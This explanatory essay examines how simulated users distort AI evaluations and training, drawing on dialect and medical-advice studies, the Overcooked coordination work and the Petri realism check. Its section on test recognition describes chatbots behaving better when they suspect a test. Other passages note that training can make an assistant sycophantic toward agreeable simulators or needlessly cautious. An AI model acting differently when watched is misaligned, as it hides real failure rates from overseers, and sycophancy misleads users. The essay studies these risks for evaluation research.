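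A stress test that finds no failures can support a rough upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 100 simulated forgetful users is misled, the true rate for such users is probably below 3 percent. If they make up 5 percent of all users, they add less than 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. This reasoning works only if the simulated users are at least as easy to mislead as the people they represent.

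It also doesn't work for tests that instruct simulated users to provoke a failure, as in the Petri audits of mental-health conversations. Those tests can find a chatbot's weaknesses, but they don't measure how often conversations would go wrong for patients.

### Does the choice of user change real verdicts?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the same agent, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

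They then picked 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded between none and all of five times with a simulated customer, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Their calibration error compares the agent's success with people and with the simulator at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|

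The weight w is the share of people's attempts at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The average success rates were much closer, at 50 percent with the simulator across the six difficulty levels and 45.2 percent with Americans, because the errors partly cancelled out. People did better than the simulator on the hardest tasks (30.8 percent against 0) and worse on moderately difficult ones (39.0 percent against 60).

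The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks probably exaggerates the first of these gaps. They classed a task as hardest if the simulated customer had failed it all five times. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 33 percent chance of five failures in a row, so repeating the simulation would probably have produced some successes too. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap on the moderately difficult tasks.

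It also can't easily explain the differences between groups, since Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. In the United States, they recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
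| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

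The effect of age differed by dialect. The oldest speakers of Standard American English did slightly better than the youngest, while the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English did worse than the youngest. Only 22 people were in the oldest African American Vernacular English group, so its figures are uncertain. A simulator that gave everyone over 55 a weaker memory would be wrong about at least one of these oldest groups.

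It would be a serious mistake for a developer to shrink the memory of simulated speakers of African American Vernacular English until their success rate fell to 39 percent. Nothing in the study suggests that the dialect groups differ in memory. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details when it served speakers of this dialect, so it may have understood them less well. The adjusted simulator would match the score, but it would misrepresent a possible fault in the agent as poor memory in the speakers.

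The reasons for failure also differed between real and simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the simulated failures but only 24 percent of the human ones, and the user alone for 40 percent of the simulated failures and 62 percent of the human ones. Developers who relied on the simulation would spend their time correcting the agent's execution and overlook how easily real customers misunderstand the agent.

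A randomised study of medical advice found an even larger gap. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

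On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. When language models played the patients, the figure was about 61 percent. A developer that required a score of 50 percent would have approved the models if it tested them with simulated patients, but rejected them if it tested them with people.

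A memory limit might close part of this gap, because people's answers often omitted a relevant condition the model had mentioned. But people also described the symptoms to the models incompletely, and deleting a simulated patient's notes on the model's replies wouldn't reproduce that.

Simulated users have done better in a test that measures what the AI system writes. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Other models recorded 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or building a relationship with the user. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would often have missed them.

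To find out whether these behaviours matter to people, the researchers prompted a chatbot to show either many of them or few, and had 1,101 people talk to one version or the other for 10 to 20 minutes. People rated the version with many of the behaviours 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the other 3.25. They also described the first version in more human terms afterwards.

This is good evidence that the test measures something real users notice. It doesn't show that people would draw out each behaviour as often as the simulated user did, because the experiment compared two deliberately different chatbots rather than real and simulated conversations with the same one. In the subset of chatbots the researchers checked, the order of the main types of behaviour did stay the same when they changed the simulated user's model or persona.

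Memory probably matters little in a five-turn chat where the score depends on the chatbot's words. It should matter more when the score depends on what the user remembers and does, as in the medical study. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their test used only one type of simulated user and that longer conversations might go differently.

### Training an assistant for the wrong user

An inaccurate simulated user makes an evaluation's result wrong, and training with one also changes the assistant itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues demonstrated this effect on training in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), before language models were commonly used to simulate users. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it.

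In one experiment, agents trained by playing with copies of themselves worked very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Other agents, trained with a separate imitation of human play, did much better with that program. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

Playing against copies works well in competitive games such as Go, and Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why cooperative games are different. In a competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play might count on 3 points and get 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it might choose a plan that earns 8 points if both players do their part, and get 1 because the human doesn't. Helping a user is cooperative, so an assistant that expects its user to remember all nine steps has a plan that fails when the user forgets.

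Carroll and colleagues trained the crude imitation of human play on a few recorded games per kitchen. It sometimes got stuck walking into its partner and predicted real people's moves poorly, but it was still a better training partner than a copy of the agent. An approximate memory limit might likewise be more useful for training than a perfect memory, even if the limit fails many tests of realism. But the imitation's benefit depended on the method. When they gave it to a planning program that relied heavily on it, the program could do much worse than one with the correct model, because the players got stuck.

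Later work on the same game, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), compared how people and the imitations divided the cooking and serving. It found that the imitations also didn't cover the full range of human play, and concluded that tests with them can't fully compare training methods. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) therefore also tested its agents with 40 real players, in two of the most complex kitchens.

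Language models simulate more varied users, but an assistant can still learn to exploit their quirks. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulated user tends to agree with the assistant's errors, training may reward the assistant for winning approval instead of solving the problem. The assistant could learn to be sycophantic, even though developers built the simulated user to make it safer.

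Training with a caricature could also make an assistant too cautious. Suppose repeating every warning reduces the share of forgetful users misled from 30 to 5 percent, but makes 3 percent of other users give up in annoyance. An assistant trained only with forgetful users would repeat every warning. Among 1,000 real users, 50 of them forgetful, this would protect about 12 people and drive away about 28. That may be worthwhile for warnings about medicines but not about delivery dates. An assistant trained with a mixture of users could learn to repeat warnings only to those who seem to need it.

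A purpose-built simulator can be better for training assistants than a general model. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Assistants trained with it did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine other user models that neither had seen in training. All nine were also simulators, so the result doesn't establish that the assistants would help people more. In the suite by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the same simulator had the lowest overall realism score of the six compared, so a simulator that is more useful for training may not be more realistic.

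Suh and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing, so an assistant couldn't get a good final result just by learning what the training judges scored highly. Other developers could adapt this precaution to memory limits by training an assistant with simulated users of some memory capacities and testing it with simulated users of others. They would still need people for the final test because, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* puts it, success with a simulator shows only that an agent "can handle that simulator".

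### When the AI system recognises a test

A system under test may also notice that the simulated user seems unrealistic and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic added the realism check to Petri to reduce this risk.

A model can consider that a conversation might be a test without acting differently. But if it did act differently, the effect could be large. Suppose a chatbot misleads 10 percent of users when it suspects nothing and none when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90 percent of test conversations, the measured rate will be 1 percent.

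A model may suspect a test because of invented files, a task that nobody would need done, or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, so its suspicion doesn't establish that the simulated user was unrealistic. Petri's realism check doesn't separate these causes, because the same auditor model writes the user's messages and simulates the surroundings. To isolate the user's effect, researchers would have to replace the simulated messages with ones written by real people and keep everything else the same.

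Without such a comparison, we can't easily tell whether memory limits would make a model more or less suspicious. A customer who loses track and repeats a question may seem more natural than one who never forgets anything, but a customer who remembers a long account number and forgets what the conversation is about may seem artificial.

### Tests that would harm people

Imperfect simulators are most justified where testing on people would be wrong, such as when checking how an untested chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. If the developer does no testing at all, the first teenagers to use the chatbot become test subjects without having agreed to it. A simulated teenager can reveal some of the failures beforehand.

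Imperfect simulated users also provide more reliable evidence when they find a failure than when they don't. If a chatbot gives a simulated teenager dangerous advice, a clinician can read the conversation and judge whether a real teenager might have written those messages. But nobody can check the conversations that the simulated users failed to produce. A developer can therefore block a release because of a failure found with a caricature, but should be much slower to approve a release because a caricature came to no harm.

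Simulators may be least accurate for people who can't be included in tests on volunteers. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend simulation in these cases, but they also cite research in which simulations portrayed marginalised groups as more uniform than they are. They criticise existing evaluations for assuming a "universal" user. Replacing that user with a single simulated depressed person would not solve most of the problem.

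Researchers can still collect some human evidence without exposing anyone to serious harm. For example, in the experiment on human-like chatbots, people had ordinary conversations, and their reactions showed which of the chatbot's behaviours affect how users see it. Testers can then look for those behaviours in simulated conversations that would be too dangerous to hold with people. A similar study could measure how well people with depression remember harmless advice from a chatbot, and testers could use the results to set the memory limits of simulated patients. Patients' memory might be worse in a crisis, so testers should try a range of limits.

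Records of real conversations are another source, since they contain rare events that no experiment could ethically create. Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies own most of these records and that using them raises serious privacy concerns. They also suggest borrowing methods from fields with more experience of risky studies, such as preparing participants and debriefing them afterwards, which would allow some tests with people that now seem unacceptable.
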